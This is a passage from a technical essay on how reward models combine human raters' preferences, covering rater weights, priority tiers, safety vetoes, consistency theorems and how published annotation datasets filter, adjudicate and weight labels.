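The common scale is also hard to estimate. Every rater prefers the tactful reply to the insult, so comparisons of those two alone cannot determine the size of the gap between their rewards. A developer has to estimate the gap indirectly, from responses of intermediate quality, or restrict the size of the rewards and accept a unit that depends partly on the restriction. Errors in the estimate carry over to the weights, so if the estimated gap is 20% too small for one rater, dividing by it inflates that rater's influence by 25%.

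Fitting one model per group, such as one for Canada and one for Kenya, needs much less data from each rater. It guarantees consistency only when whole groups merge, because the raters within each group are still pooled. Another compromise is to learn the features from everyone's comparisons and then fit only a short list of coefficients for each rater. Averaging the coefficients gives a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, whereas averaging 40 separate networks means running all 40 on every response. Consistency is then guaranteed only while the features stay fixed. If the developer retrains them each time raters join or leave, the existing raters' rewards change too, and the model for two merged groups may not keep a preference that both groups shared.

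## What the theorem implies for giving some raters priority

A developer who wants an expert's judgement to count for more than a layperson's can give the expert a larger weight or a higher tier. If the expert has a weight of 10 and each layperson has a weight of 1, the expert has half the influence in a group with ten laypeople and about 9% in a group with a hundred. If the expert is in a higher tier, the expert has all the influence in both groups.

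The theorem rules out a compromise in which the expert always has half the total weight and the laypeople share the rest equally. Under this rule, a single layperson would count as much as the expert, but only half as much once a second layperson joined. The triangle argument showed that the ratio of two raters' weights cannot depend on who else is present.

### What tiers cost

Raters in lower tiers cannot correct a mistake made in the top tier. If the only top-tier rater misreads a response, the collective reward reflects that misreading, even if a thousand lower-tier raters read the response correctly.

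Lower tiers cannot even break ties. Suppose rater z from the earlier example, who values the short reply *a* and the longer reply *b* at 0.9 each, is the only rater in the top tier, and everyone in the lower tiers prefers *b*. The group is then indifferent between the two replies. Training doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses, so the language model keeps producing *a* and *b* in the same ratio as before.

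This violates strict consistency, since nobody opposes the preference for *b*. Ties between lotteries are unavoidable, even if exact ties between single responses are rare, so strict consistency allows only one tier.

An obvious repair is to compare responses by the top tier's reward and use the next tier's only to break ties. This rule is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, and it is strictly consistent. For any two lotteries, each group has a list of weighted reward differences, one for each tier, and the first nonzero entry determines its preference. Merging two groups adds their lists. If the first nonzero entry is positive in both lists, or positive in one while the other is all zeros, the first nonzero entry of their sum is also positive.

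But no single real-valued reward can represent this rule. Suppose a reward function assigned 0.91 to *b*, 0.90 to *a* and 0 to the insult. A lottery that gives *b* with probability 0.999 and the insult otherwise would have an expected reward of 0.909, which is more than *a*'s 0.90. Yet z values that lottery at 0.999 × 0.9 ≈ 0.899 and *a* at 0.9, so the lexicographic rule prefers *a*. If the rewards for *a* and *b* were closer together, the same conflict would arise at a smaller chance of the insult.

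Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the general result to Melvin Hausner, who showed in 1954 that rankings of this kind need a list of rewards instead of one number. A developer would have to learn the whole list. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method that fits several reward functions, in order of priority, to counts of how often people preferred one option to another. Optimizing a language model against such a list is harder than optimizing it against one reward. Shakerinava and colleagues consider this approach appropriate only for aims that cannot be traded off.

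A simpler approximation keeps one tier and gives each expert a weight of 1,000. Laypeople then break ties and near-ties, and the rule is strictly consistent. However, a thousand laypeople together can match one expert, which is a drawback or perhaps an advantage.

### Raters who differ only slightly

Tiers also conflict with the idea that similar raters should have similar influence. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi let each rater be a point in a space of characteristics. Their continuity condition requires that if we replace one member of a group with people more and more like that member, the group's output approaches its original value. This also applies to groups of one, so similar raters must have similar rewards. A skill score alone is therefore not enough to describe a rater, because two people with the same score can disagree. The description could combine the score with the rater's rewards.

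By Theorem 3, this condition, together with weighted averaging and strong richness, implies that weights vary continuously and that every rater has the same rank as all sufficiently similar raters. Rank therefore cannot change along a straight line from one rater's characteristics to another's if every point on the line is a possible rater. Theorem 4 accordingly shows that there is only one tier whenever the set of possible raters is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two raters. This theorem requires only ordinary richness rather than strong richness.

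A skill cut-off is an example of what continuity rules out. Suppose nine raters score 70 on a test and value *a* at 0.8, while a tenth scores 79 and values it at 0.2. The pass mark for the top tier is 80, so all ten are in the lower tier and, with equal weights, the group values *a* at 0.74. If the tenth rater gains one point, the group's value falls to 0.2, because that rater is now alone in the top tier. A strict ranking by score is more extreme, since a rater one point behind the leader has no influence but would have all of it after gaining two points. Few tests are accurate enough to justify such large shifts in influence over one or two points.

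A weight that doubles every ten points avoids the jump. The tenth rater's extra point would then lower the group's value only from 0.697 to 0.691.

A developer can still defend tiers by arguing that no raters fall between them. If all that matters is whether someone holds a medical licence, doctors and everyone else form two separate clusters, and Theorem 3 requires equal rank only within each. This defence is reasonable when the licence itself confers authority, but less so when the licence stands in for skill, which varies by degrees among both doctors and everyone else.

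### Testing common policies

A fixed weight of ten passes every test in the theorem. Policies that make an expert's priority conditional usually fail, though for different reasons.

Suppose an expert overrides the others only when confident, meaning that the expert's rewards for two responses differ by at least 0.5. The expert gives responses *a*, *b* and *c* rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and everyone else gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The expert is confident about *a* and *c*, so the group ranks *a* above *c*. The others decide the remaining pairs, and they rank *c* above *b* and *b* above *a*. These rankings form a cycle, so the policy violates the assumption that a group has one reward function.

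The cycle disappears if the expert declares confidence once for the whole prompt. A confident expert then forms a top tier for that prompt, and this rule is weakly but not strictly consistent. A better rule could increase the expert's weight with the expert's own confidence. This rule is also strictly consistent, because the weight doesn't depend on any other rater.

A safety rater's absolute veto fails differently, because it is a lexicographic rule and no single real-valued reward can represent it. Under such a veto, no benefit can make up for any chance of an unsafe response. Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition Safety First and prove that it leads to ranking lotteries by their probability of safety, with expected reward deciding only between lotteries that are equally safe.

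Forcing the veto into a single reward makes the problem worse. Suppose a safety rater s values *a* at 1 and *b* at 0 and vetoes *b*, while the only other rater, x, values *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0.8. The developer gives *b* the same reward as the insult, 0, and uses x's value for *a*, so the group values *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0. An even mixture of *a* and *b* is then worth 0.5 to each rater but 0.1 to the group. Both raters prefer the mixture to a 40% chance of the tactful reply, but the group prefers the 40% chance, which violates even weak consistency.

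A large penalty is consistent, but it does not give a rater a veto. If s values *b* at −100, everyone else values it at 0.8, and all have equal weights, the average is positive once there are more than 125 other raters. In a route-planning example from Shakerinava and colleagues, a penalty for risk similarly produces a shorter path that crosses the unsafe area, while a lexicographic rule avoids that area.

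A veto therefore works better as a limit outside the average. For protected rights, *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which discusses how to divide authority over shared decisions, recommends removing the forbidden options first and then weighing people's preferences over the rest. For a language model, the limit would have to be a tolerance, such as one unsafe response in a million, because the model gives almost every response some probability. Under a strict lexicographic rule, helpfulness would count only between equally safe versions of a model, and two versions would almost never be exactly equally safe.

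Priority that lapses when enough people disagree can fail weak consistency on a single pair of responses. Suppose an expert decides unless three or more laypeople object, in which case the majority decides. Two offices each have one expert who prefers *a* and two laypeople who prefer *b*. Each office ranks *a* first. Together they have four objectors, so the majority decides and ranks *b* first. The failure disappears if the threshold grows with the number of experts, for instance to ten objectors per expert, but on a single pair that rule is a weighted vote in which each expert counts ten times.

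In some recent training methods, influence lapses in a similar way. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability w, the probability that the label reports the true preference instead of its opposite. If the fitted rewards imply a 90% chance of a label when w is 1, the chance is 50% when w is 1/2 and 10% when w is 0. A comparison with w = 1/2 therefore has no effect on the rewards, and one with a lower w counts in favour of the response the rater rejected. The method relies on most comparisons being reliable and adjusts the minority that don't fit. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives a comparison more weight when reliable raters agree about it, so a rater's influence depends on who else labelled the same pair.

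These failures are acceptable if raters serve as measuring instruments, because a rater's agreement with others is then evidence of accuracy, and ignoring it would waste information. If raters are voters, the same methods treat a minority's values as mistakes.

Developers can avoid this dependence on others by judging reliability from each rater's own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether raters give the same answer when a question is repeated later, in different words or with the responses reordered. The developer would then multiply each rater's part of the training loss by the resulting score. Because the score depends only on that rater, it can serve as a fixed weight, although weighting the loss is not quite the same as weighting the rewards. They also list the option of using the rater's worst result on any check, so one poor result can disqualify a rater. Disqualification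 differs from placement in a lower tier, because lower-tier raters still decide when no higher-tier rater is present.

### Priority that nobody chose

As the first section showed, pooling gives more influence to raters who supply more labels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, the pooled model benefits each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery over raters would. For each question, the lottery draws a rater with probability equal to that rater's share of the labels and follows that rater's choice. The result requires each question to be as common in training as in use.

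These shares weight the raters' choices rather than their rewards, so equal numbers of labels do not produce an equal-weight average of rewards. Suppose one rater's log-odds of choosing *a* over *b* are 2 and another's are 0. The average is 1, which corresponds to choosing *a* 73% of the time. But the two raters choose *a* 88% and 50% of the time, so if they supply equal numbers of labels, 69% of the labels favor *a*. To reach 73%, the first rater would have to supply 61% of the labels. If the log-odds were 0.2 and 0, the first rater would have to supply almost exactly half. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can reproduce any weighted average of the raters' rewards by adjusting label shares, but the shares have to differ from question to question.

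Decisive raters also gain influence. A rater who chooses *a* over *b* 90% of the time has a reward gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 favouring *a*. A rater who chooses *b* 60% of the time has a gap of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 favouring *b*. If a developer averages these gaps without putting the raters on a common scale, one decisive rater outweighs five hesitant ones, since 2.20/0.41 ≈ 5.4. In pooled data with equal numbers of labels per rater, one decisive rater counts as much as four hesitant ones, because 90% is 40 percentage points from an even split and 60% is 10.

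This would be reasonable if decisiveness reflected how much people cared, but a rater may be decisive only because they follow a simple habit, such as always choosing the shorter response. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, because populations with different average rewards can produce identical choices. They mention how long a rater takes to decide as a possible additional clue.

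Rewarding decisiveness also encourages exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when pooled choices are noisy, a rater gains by acting more certain, and gains more the further they exaggerate. A common scale removes this automatic advantage. A developer who thinks decisive raters deserve more influence can then openly give them larger weights.

### Who should count for more

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi write that they do not focus on the choice of weights, and their theorem gives no reason to rank any rater above the others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) likewise leaves it to developers to consider who the stakeholders are, who should give feedback, and how much expertise and credibility should matter.

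With equal weights, nobody has to estimate each rater's quality or explain to a rater why their values count for less. But the raters are rarely the people with the strongest claim to be heard. Weighting forty contractors equally does not give millions of users an equal say, particularly if the contractors had to pass a test that most users would fail.

The case for expertise is strongest on questions of fact, but even there the arithmetic supports giving experts larger weights instead of a higher tier. Suppose raters judge independently which of two responses is correct. A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so each vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time has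 a weight of 0.41, so the expert should count as much as about 5.4 laypeople. Only an expert who was never wrong would deserve a higher tier, because the weight is infinite only when p is 1. A majority of 101 laypeople who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time, so letting the expert overrule them would make the answers worse. This argument is considerably weaker if the raters' judgements are not independent.

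Expertise is also hard to measure without an answer key. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise number for each rater while training the model, and it ordered the raters well in all fifteen tests. On four datasets with more than two possible answers, it estimated reliable raters' expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99, against a true score of 0.9. On a dataset with two possible answers, the reliable rater's estimate fell to 0.28. This last result is more relevant to preference comparisons, which usually have two possible answers.

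The best judges may also not resemble the users. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) calls for data that reflect the preferences of the model's intended audience, which can be extremely broad. It also calls for raters with enough expertise, who are hard to hire for judging long responses. For the wedding question, it isn't even clear what expertise would be relevant.

A third argument is that people should count in proportion to how much a decision affects them. *The Axiom of Consent* defends this as a way to stop a large group with little at stake from overriding a small group that bears the consequences. For instance, patients with a rare disease might get more weight in deciding how a model discusses it. The paper also concedes that stakes are difficult to compare, may depend on the decision itself, and give people a reason to exaggerate. It recommends testing whether the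 result holds under other plausible measures of stakes. Stakes also differ between questions, so one fixed weight per person cannot capture them.

Representativeness means that the raters stand for a wider population. A developer might decide that Canadian and Kenyan raters should each have half the influence, however many there are of each. This is the constant-share policy from the start of the section, and it again fails because each new Canadian rater lowers the weight of the other Canadians relative to the Kenyans. The per-country reward models described earlier, each with a fixed weight, avoid the problem as long as only whole countries merge. Representativeness also gives small minorities little influence, since a group that makes up 2% of the population gets 2% of the influence.

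### Effects on people's welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare how several rules for combining people's preferences affect those people. They measure each person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than random choices would be.

Maximizing weighted welfare means choosing, on every question, the response with the higher weighted average of people's rewards, which is the theorem's single-tier rule. The rule requires people to report honestly how strongly they feel, and it can leave some of them worse off than random choices would.

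Random dictatorship, the lottery over raters described earlier, uses chances that the designer fixes in advance. Nobody can gain by misreporting, and a single model can match or closely approximate the lottery's average effect on everyone. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose nine people prefer *a* by 0.01 and one prefers *b* by 0.9. With equal chances, the rule gives *a* 90% of the time, which is worse in total than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible welfare has no limit short of everything in the worst case. They also measured it on real preferences, with equal weights and equal chances for everyone:

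| Preferences about | Share of welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the share of people who favour the majority's choice minus the share who favour the other option. The loss was smaller where people agreed more.

A designer can also limit harm directly by setting a floor for everyone's welfare and maximizing the weighted total subject to it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the outcome also maximizes a total in which some of the people at the floor have extra weight. How much extra weight they have depends on everyone else. Suppose two people prefer *a* by 0.6, one prefers *b* by 0.6, and their weights are equal. Without a floor, the model always gives *a*, and the dissenter's welfare is −0.3. A floor of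 −0.1 limits *a* to two-thirds of the answers. Maximizing a weighted total can lead to a mixture only if the weighted preferences cancel out, so the dissenter must count as much as the other two combined. If two more people who prefer *a* join, the floor still limits *a* to two-thirds, but the dissenter must count as much as the other four combined.

This violates strict consistency. With the adjusted weights, the first three people are collectively indifferent and the two newcomers prefer *a*, so the group of five should prefer *a*, but it is also indifferent. A designer may accept this violation because the floor is meant to stop a growing majority from harming the dissenter further.

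Giving some raters priority can substantially reduce everyone else's welfare. In the data from 2,387 raters of language-model responses, weighted welfare, pooling and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random choices would have. Harm limits prevented this but lowered average welfare, and tighter limits lowered it more. Most of that loss was due to a small number of people at the floor.

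Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that adjustable weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them. They add that pooling already distributes influence and harm, because someone chooses who joins the labelling pool. They leave open who should have the authority to decide.

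## How documented annotation pipelines weight and rank raters

Developers seldom give raters explicit weights. Instead, how much each rater counts depends on whom developers hire, how many people label each item and how they handle disagreements. Some common practices, such as an entry test with a fixed answer key, are compatible with the theorem. Others make a rater's influence depend on who else labelled the same item, which the theorem rules out.

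### What developers disclose

The fullest recent account is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes 40,476 comparisons of responses to general questions, science questions, coding tasks and prompts in 13 languages other than English. Raters scored each pair from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better) and could not declare a tie. The researchers removed a pair if even one rater marked both responses as invalid.

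The companies behind the leading chatbots publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose, and it added indicators about how they acquire data. The average score was 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), which describes disclosure of critical data as deficient across the industry. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as one of Anthropic's five data acquisition methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, adds that workers hired through outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Neither statement gives the number of raters, the number of labels per item, the rate of agreement or the rule for settling disagreements.

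Older disclosures are uneven too. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found little more about the preference data for Meta's Llama 2 than a count of over a million binary comparisons. For Llama 3, it found a total of ten million samples that mixed preference data with example answers. OpenAI disclosed more about InstructGPT, and Coyne uses its paper to work out who could overrule whom. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

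Builders of public datasets and benchmarks usually give more detail. The table adds NVIDIA's first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023); MultiPref, the dataset used in *Whose Gold?*; and two reward-model benchmarks, *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) and *OSReward* (2026).

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per item | What happens when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward | 6 graduate students and 3 senior reviewers | 3 | The senior reviewers decide |
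| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400, from 77 countries and regions | 3 to 5 | The closest three scores count, unless they are too far apart |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Experts hired through the company Surge AI | 3 | The majority decides |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000, all in the United States | 3, or 5 after a wide disagreement | The closest three scores count, unless they are too far apart |
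| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and screened experts | 2 from each pool | Users of the data choose a rule |
| HelpSteer | About 200, all in the United States | 1 | Nobody can tell |

### One label per item

Collecting one label per item lets a developer cover the most prompts for a given budget. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this approach on three emotion-labelling datasets. On one of them, the first extra label for an item reduced the error in predicting a panel's votes by 0.583 nats (a unit of log-likelihood), and the second by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed number of labels over many items worked better than concentrating them on a few in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, with a statistically significant difference in 14. The paper warns that these findings may not hold for other projects.

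A developer whose data has only one rater per conversation cannot directly measure agreement between raters or tell a careless rater from one with unusual tastes. *Whose Gold?* could not compare raters in PRISM, a large preference dataset, for this reason.

In the theorem's terms, collecting one label per item is the simplest form of pooling. Each prompt has a single rater, so raters' preferences mix only through the features that prompts share. If two groups of raters judge different kinds of prompts, this mixing can reverse a preference that both groups hold, as in the example with warmth and detail.

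### Majority vote

Under majority vote, a rater's label affects the training data only when the others are closely divided. With three raters, a label decides the outcome only if the other two disagree. When only one response is disputed, majority vote behaves like the median discussed earlier, but with several responses it can violate even weak consistency.

Suppose, for example, that a developer takes a majority vote on each pair of responses among the fifteen raters from the Kemeny's rule example, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the winners, with a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite. With one label per pair, this model ranks responses by how many majority votes they win.

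- Among the first ten raters, *a* beats *c*, *c* beats *b* and *b* beats *a*. Each response wins once, so all three get the same reward.
- Among the other five, *a* wins twice, *b* once and *c* never, so *a* ranks above *b*.
- Among all fifteen, *b* beats both *a* and *c* by eight votes to seven, so *b* ranks above *a*.

One group is indifferent between *a* and *b* and the other prefers *a*, but together they prefer *b*. Training on all the individual votes would have kept *a* first, because the Borda count adds up the margin of each victory, which majority vote discards.

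Majority vote is easier to defend in Multimodal RewardBench, where three experts judge matters such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The experts also had instructions to concentrate on major errors and omissions. This narrowed the question and raised agreement, so the majority had less disagreement to override.

### Averaging scores

Averaging numerical scores comes closest to the rule in the theorem. If every rater scored every response, averaging would put them all in a single tier with equal weights, and merging two groups of raters would never reverse a preference they shared. In practice, each response gets about three raters from a pool of a thousand or more, so two responses' averages may come from different people, and one response can score higher because its raters were more generous. HelpSteer2's raters scored both responses to a prompt one after the other, which removes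 this problem within a prompt.

Averaging also needs a common scale, which raw scores may not provide. Suppose one rater scores *a* at 5 and *b* at 1, while two others score *a* at 2 and *b* at 3. The averages are 3 for *a* and about 2.3 for *b*, so the rater who uses the whole scale outweighs the two who stay near the middle.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the loss on each pair of responses by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The paper compares this to showing the model the stronger preferences more often. The weighting raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response.

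Strong ratings may reflect how raters were trained rather than how strongly they feel. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by the contractor Scale AI mostly chose scores near −2 or 2, while those managed by another contractor, Translated, clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, though the Translated raters also saw different prompts, which may have been easier. If training explains the difference, weighting ratings by strength would give Scale AI's raters more influence because of how they were taught to use the scale.

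### Discarding labels that disagree

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected three labels for each response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. They kept the three closest labels and left out prompts whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points. The contractor also removed raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. About half of all the labels collected were excluded from the dataset. The two later datasets also kept the three closest labels.

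A smaller version of this rule averages the closest two of three scores. If the raters give 1, 4 and 5, the result is 4.5, so the 4 counts for half and the 1 for nothing. If the third rater gives 2 instead of 5, the result is 1.5, and the 4 counts for nothing. The first two raters give the same scores in both cases, but the third rater's score determines which of them overrides the other. Neither fixed weights nor tiers can produce this pattern.

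The rule can also reverse a shared preference. Suppose everyone gives a rival response a score of 3:

- Two raters give *a* scores of 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, so they prefer *a*.
- Two others give *a* scores of 2 and 4. Their average is 3, so they are indifferent.
- Among all four, the closest scores are the two 2s. The group values *a* at 2 and prefers the rival.

Keeping three scores instead of two does not help. The rule drops the 1 from 1, 4, 5 and 5, but it drops the 4 from 1, 4, 2 and 2.

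Agreement measured after filtering overstates how much the raters originally agreed. NVIDIA's researchers use weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw scores. Keeping the three closest scores for each pair, and dropping pairs where these differed by more than two points, raised it to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average score rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was likewise measured on the labels kept after filtering.

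Part of any rise in agreement from keeping the closest three of five labels is automatic. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three must make the same choice, so the three labels kept will agree perfectly even if the raters know nothing about the responses.

The case for filtering is that an outlying label is often a slip, and a model trained on slips learns noise. How often this is true depends on why raters disagree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out, and examined samples of the disagreements, each of which could have several causes. In HelpSteer2, 44% involved how long the response should be, 32% its format, 22% an ambiguous prompt and 24% errors in a response. In MultiPref, 14% involved errors. Filtering out outlying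 labels therefore removes many real differences in preference along with the mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can reflect subjectivity, and describe their two-point limit as a balance between reducing noise and keeping enough data.

Screening raters against a fixed answer key avoids the problem with consistency. InstructGPT's researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. Whether applicants passed depended on their own answers and the key, not on the other applicants, so the raters who passed could have fixed weights. Theorem 6 allows this kind of dependence. Such screening is also the paternalism that Börgers and Choo describe, because the researchers favour people who share their judgement. Removing raters who disagree with their colleagues, however, makes each rater's treatment depend on who else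 is in the pool. If eight people like long answers and two like short ones, the two look unreliable, but they would look normal if ten more people with their taste joined.

Ghafouri and colleagues would also apply their repeated-question checks to items. Developers would review, revise or exclude an item if too few raters repeated their first answer when asked again. An item on which half the raters consistently prefer *a* and half consistently prefer *b* would pass this test, but it would fail NVIDIA's if the preferences were strong.

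### Learning each rater's reliability

A gentler alternative to discarding labels is to estimate how reliable each rater is and weight the labels accordingly. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has a true answer. Each rater i has a table C_i, where C_i(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the truth is k. Given the labels l_i on an item, the probability that the true answer is k is proportional to

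π_k × Π C_i(k, l_i),

where π_k is how common the answer k is overall and the product runs over the item's raters. The method alternates between two steps. It uses the current tables to estimate the true answers, then uses those answers to re-estimate the tables, until neither changes much. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applies the method to two AI classifiers, states the assumption behind the product: once the truth is fixed, the raters' errors are independent.

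If the tables never changed, the votes would have fixed weights. For a rater who is right with probability p on either answer, the weight would be ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the argument for expertise. But the method learns the tables from everyone's labels, so a rater's weight depends on who the other raters are. Suppose x and z give opposite answers on ten pairs, and y sides with x on nine of them. The method starts from the majority answers, which are always y's, and estimates that x is right 90% of the time and z 10%. Their weights are 2.20 and −2.20, so a vote by z for *a* counts as evidence for *b*. Replacing y with someone who sides with z on nine pairs swaps the weights of x and z.

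On factual questions, where agreement is evidence of accuracy, this dependence can help. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated votes by raters of known accuracy, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when no rater was adversarial. However, a product name has a correct category, while there may be no correct answer about which reply about a wedding is better.

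The equivalent for reward models adds a reliability parameter to the Bradley–Terry model. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The first gives each rater a fixed probability of reporting the label that the shared rewards imply. If that probability is 0.9, the rater picks the worse response at least 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The second multiplies the reward gap by β, so errors become rarer as the gap grows. With β = 0.5, a rater picks the better response 88% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99% of the time when it is 10.

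Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the β version. A rater with β = 1 follows the shared rewards, one with β = 0 answers at random, and one with β = −1 tends to choose the worse response. Their algorithm repeatedly updates each rater's β by the formula

β = Σ d / (2 Σ κ d²),

where d is the current reward of the response the rater chose minus that of the response the rater rejected, and κ is a positive number that starts at 1/4 if the predicted probabilities are even. It then refits the rewards using the new values of β.

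A rater's β depends on other raters' labels too, because d comes from rewards fitted to everyone's labels. A rater who made four comparisons between responses whose rewards differ by 1, and chose the higher-reward response three times, gets β = (3 − 1)/(2 × 1/4 × 4) = 1. If other raters' labels had put the same responses in the opposite order, the same four choices would give β = −1, and the algorithm would treat the rater as an adversary.

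The method helps only modestly with ordinary raters. Shejole and colleagues tested it on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 raters of which of two people looked older. Against the people's true ages, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. On 11,763 judgements of which of two passages was harder to read, it scored 69.59% and Bradley–Terry 68.04%, while an older method, Crowd-BT, did slightly better than both at 70.02%. The advantage became large only when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44.4% of the pool. Both tasks have an external standard, so the results don't show what happens when unusual raters accurately report their own preferences.

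A developer can make raters' weights depend less on who the other raters are by setting some raters' reliability in advance. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled videos, starts its in-house experts with the equivalent of 50 correct labels for each possible answer. If an expert then disagreed with the estimated truth ten times in a row on one answer, the expert's estimated accuracy for that answer would fall only to 50/60, or about 83%. The experts' weights are therefore large and nearly constant, much like the heavy weight within a single tier suggested in the previous section as a substitute for a higher tier.

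### Senior reviewers

Adjudication by senior staff most resembles ranking raters in tiers. For OSReward, three graduate students independently judged each recording of an AI system operating a computer and wrote down their reasons. When they disagreed, the case went to reviewers with research experience in the field. Labelling and review took about 800 hours.

The reviewers see only the cases on which the students disagree, so they are not a higher tier in the theorem's sense, which would also decide the cases on which the students agree. This can break weak consistency. Suppose one office has two raters who both choose *a*, and two reviewers who would have chosen *b* but never see the case. In another office the raters split, and the only reviewer chooses *a*. Both offices choose *a*. If the offices merge, the four raters disagree, all three reviewers examine the case, and *b* wins by two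 votes to one.

Sending every case to the reviewers would create a true tier, but it would make the other raters' labels redundant. Selective review makes sense when the reviewers are better at the same task, since agreement among three independent people suggests that a case is easy. It is harder to justify when the raters represent the public and the reviewers work for the developer, because the developer then decides exactly the questions that divide the public.

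Reviewers can also change which response wins without rating any themselves, by excluding other people's labels. In HelpSteer2, the contractor's staff reviewed each label at least twice, and both the contractor and NVIDIA's researchers excluded labels.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, place human raters above AI ones. They collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after curation. They trained a "gold" reward model only on comparisons that people had verified. One of their filters keeps a comparison if its original label matches the gold model's and also matches either a group of language models or the best reward model trained so far. The gold model can therefore reject a label, but its agreement alone is not enough to keep one. In an experimental version, they also reversed some of the rejected labels and trained on those,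 which raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a label gives whoever supplied it a negative weight, which the theorem does not allow. This objection is weaker here than it would be if people had supplied all the labels, because many of the labels in public datasets came from language models.

### Choosing the panel

Jury learning makes the developer's choice of raters explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then allocates seats on a jury to groups of raters, such as six of twelve seats to women. The system repeatedly fills the seats at random from those groups, averages each jury's predicted judgements, and reports the median of these averages. Coyne counts this as treating raters as authorities, since they matter because of who they are.

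Giving each group a fixed number of seats is the constant-share policy from the previous section, so it is consistent only if the developer treats each group as a single unit.

Taking the median adds a small complication, because it can differ from the average. If a jury had one seat and three possible jurors, who would give scores of 0, 0 and 1, most juries would return 0. The median would then be 0, although the average is 1/3. With more jurors on each jury, the juries' averages cluster around the overall average and the difference shrinks. A developer who wanted to use this system as a reward model could avoid the problem by averaging over juries.

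### Effects on the reward model

Few studies change only the aggregation rule. Zhang and colleagues did this with reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either a single combined label for each pair or every rater's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the Bradley–Terry model trained on combined labels assigned an average win probability of 79% to the response it scored higher, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%.

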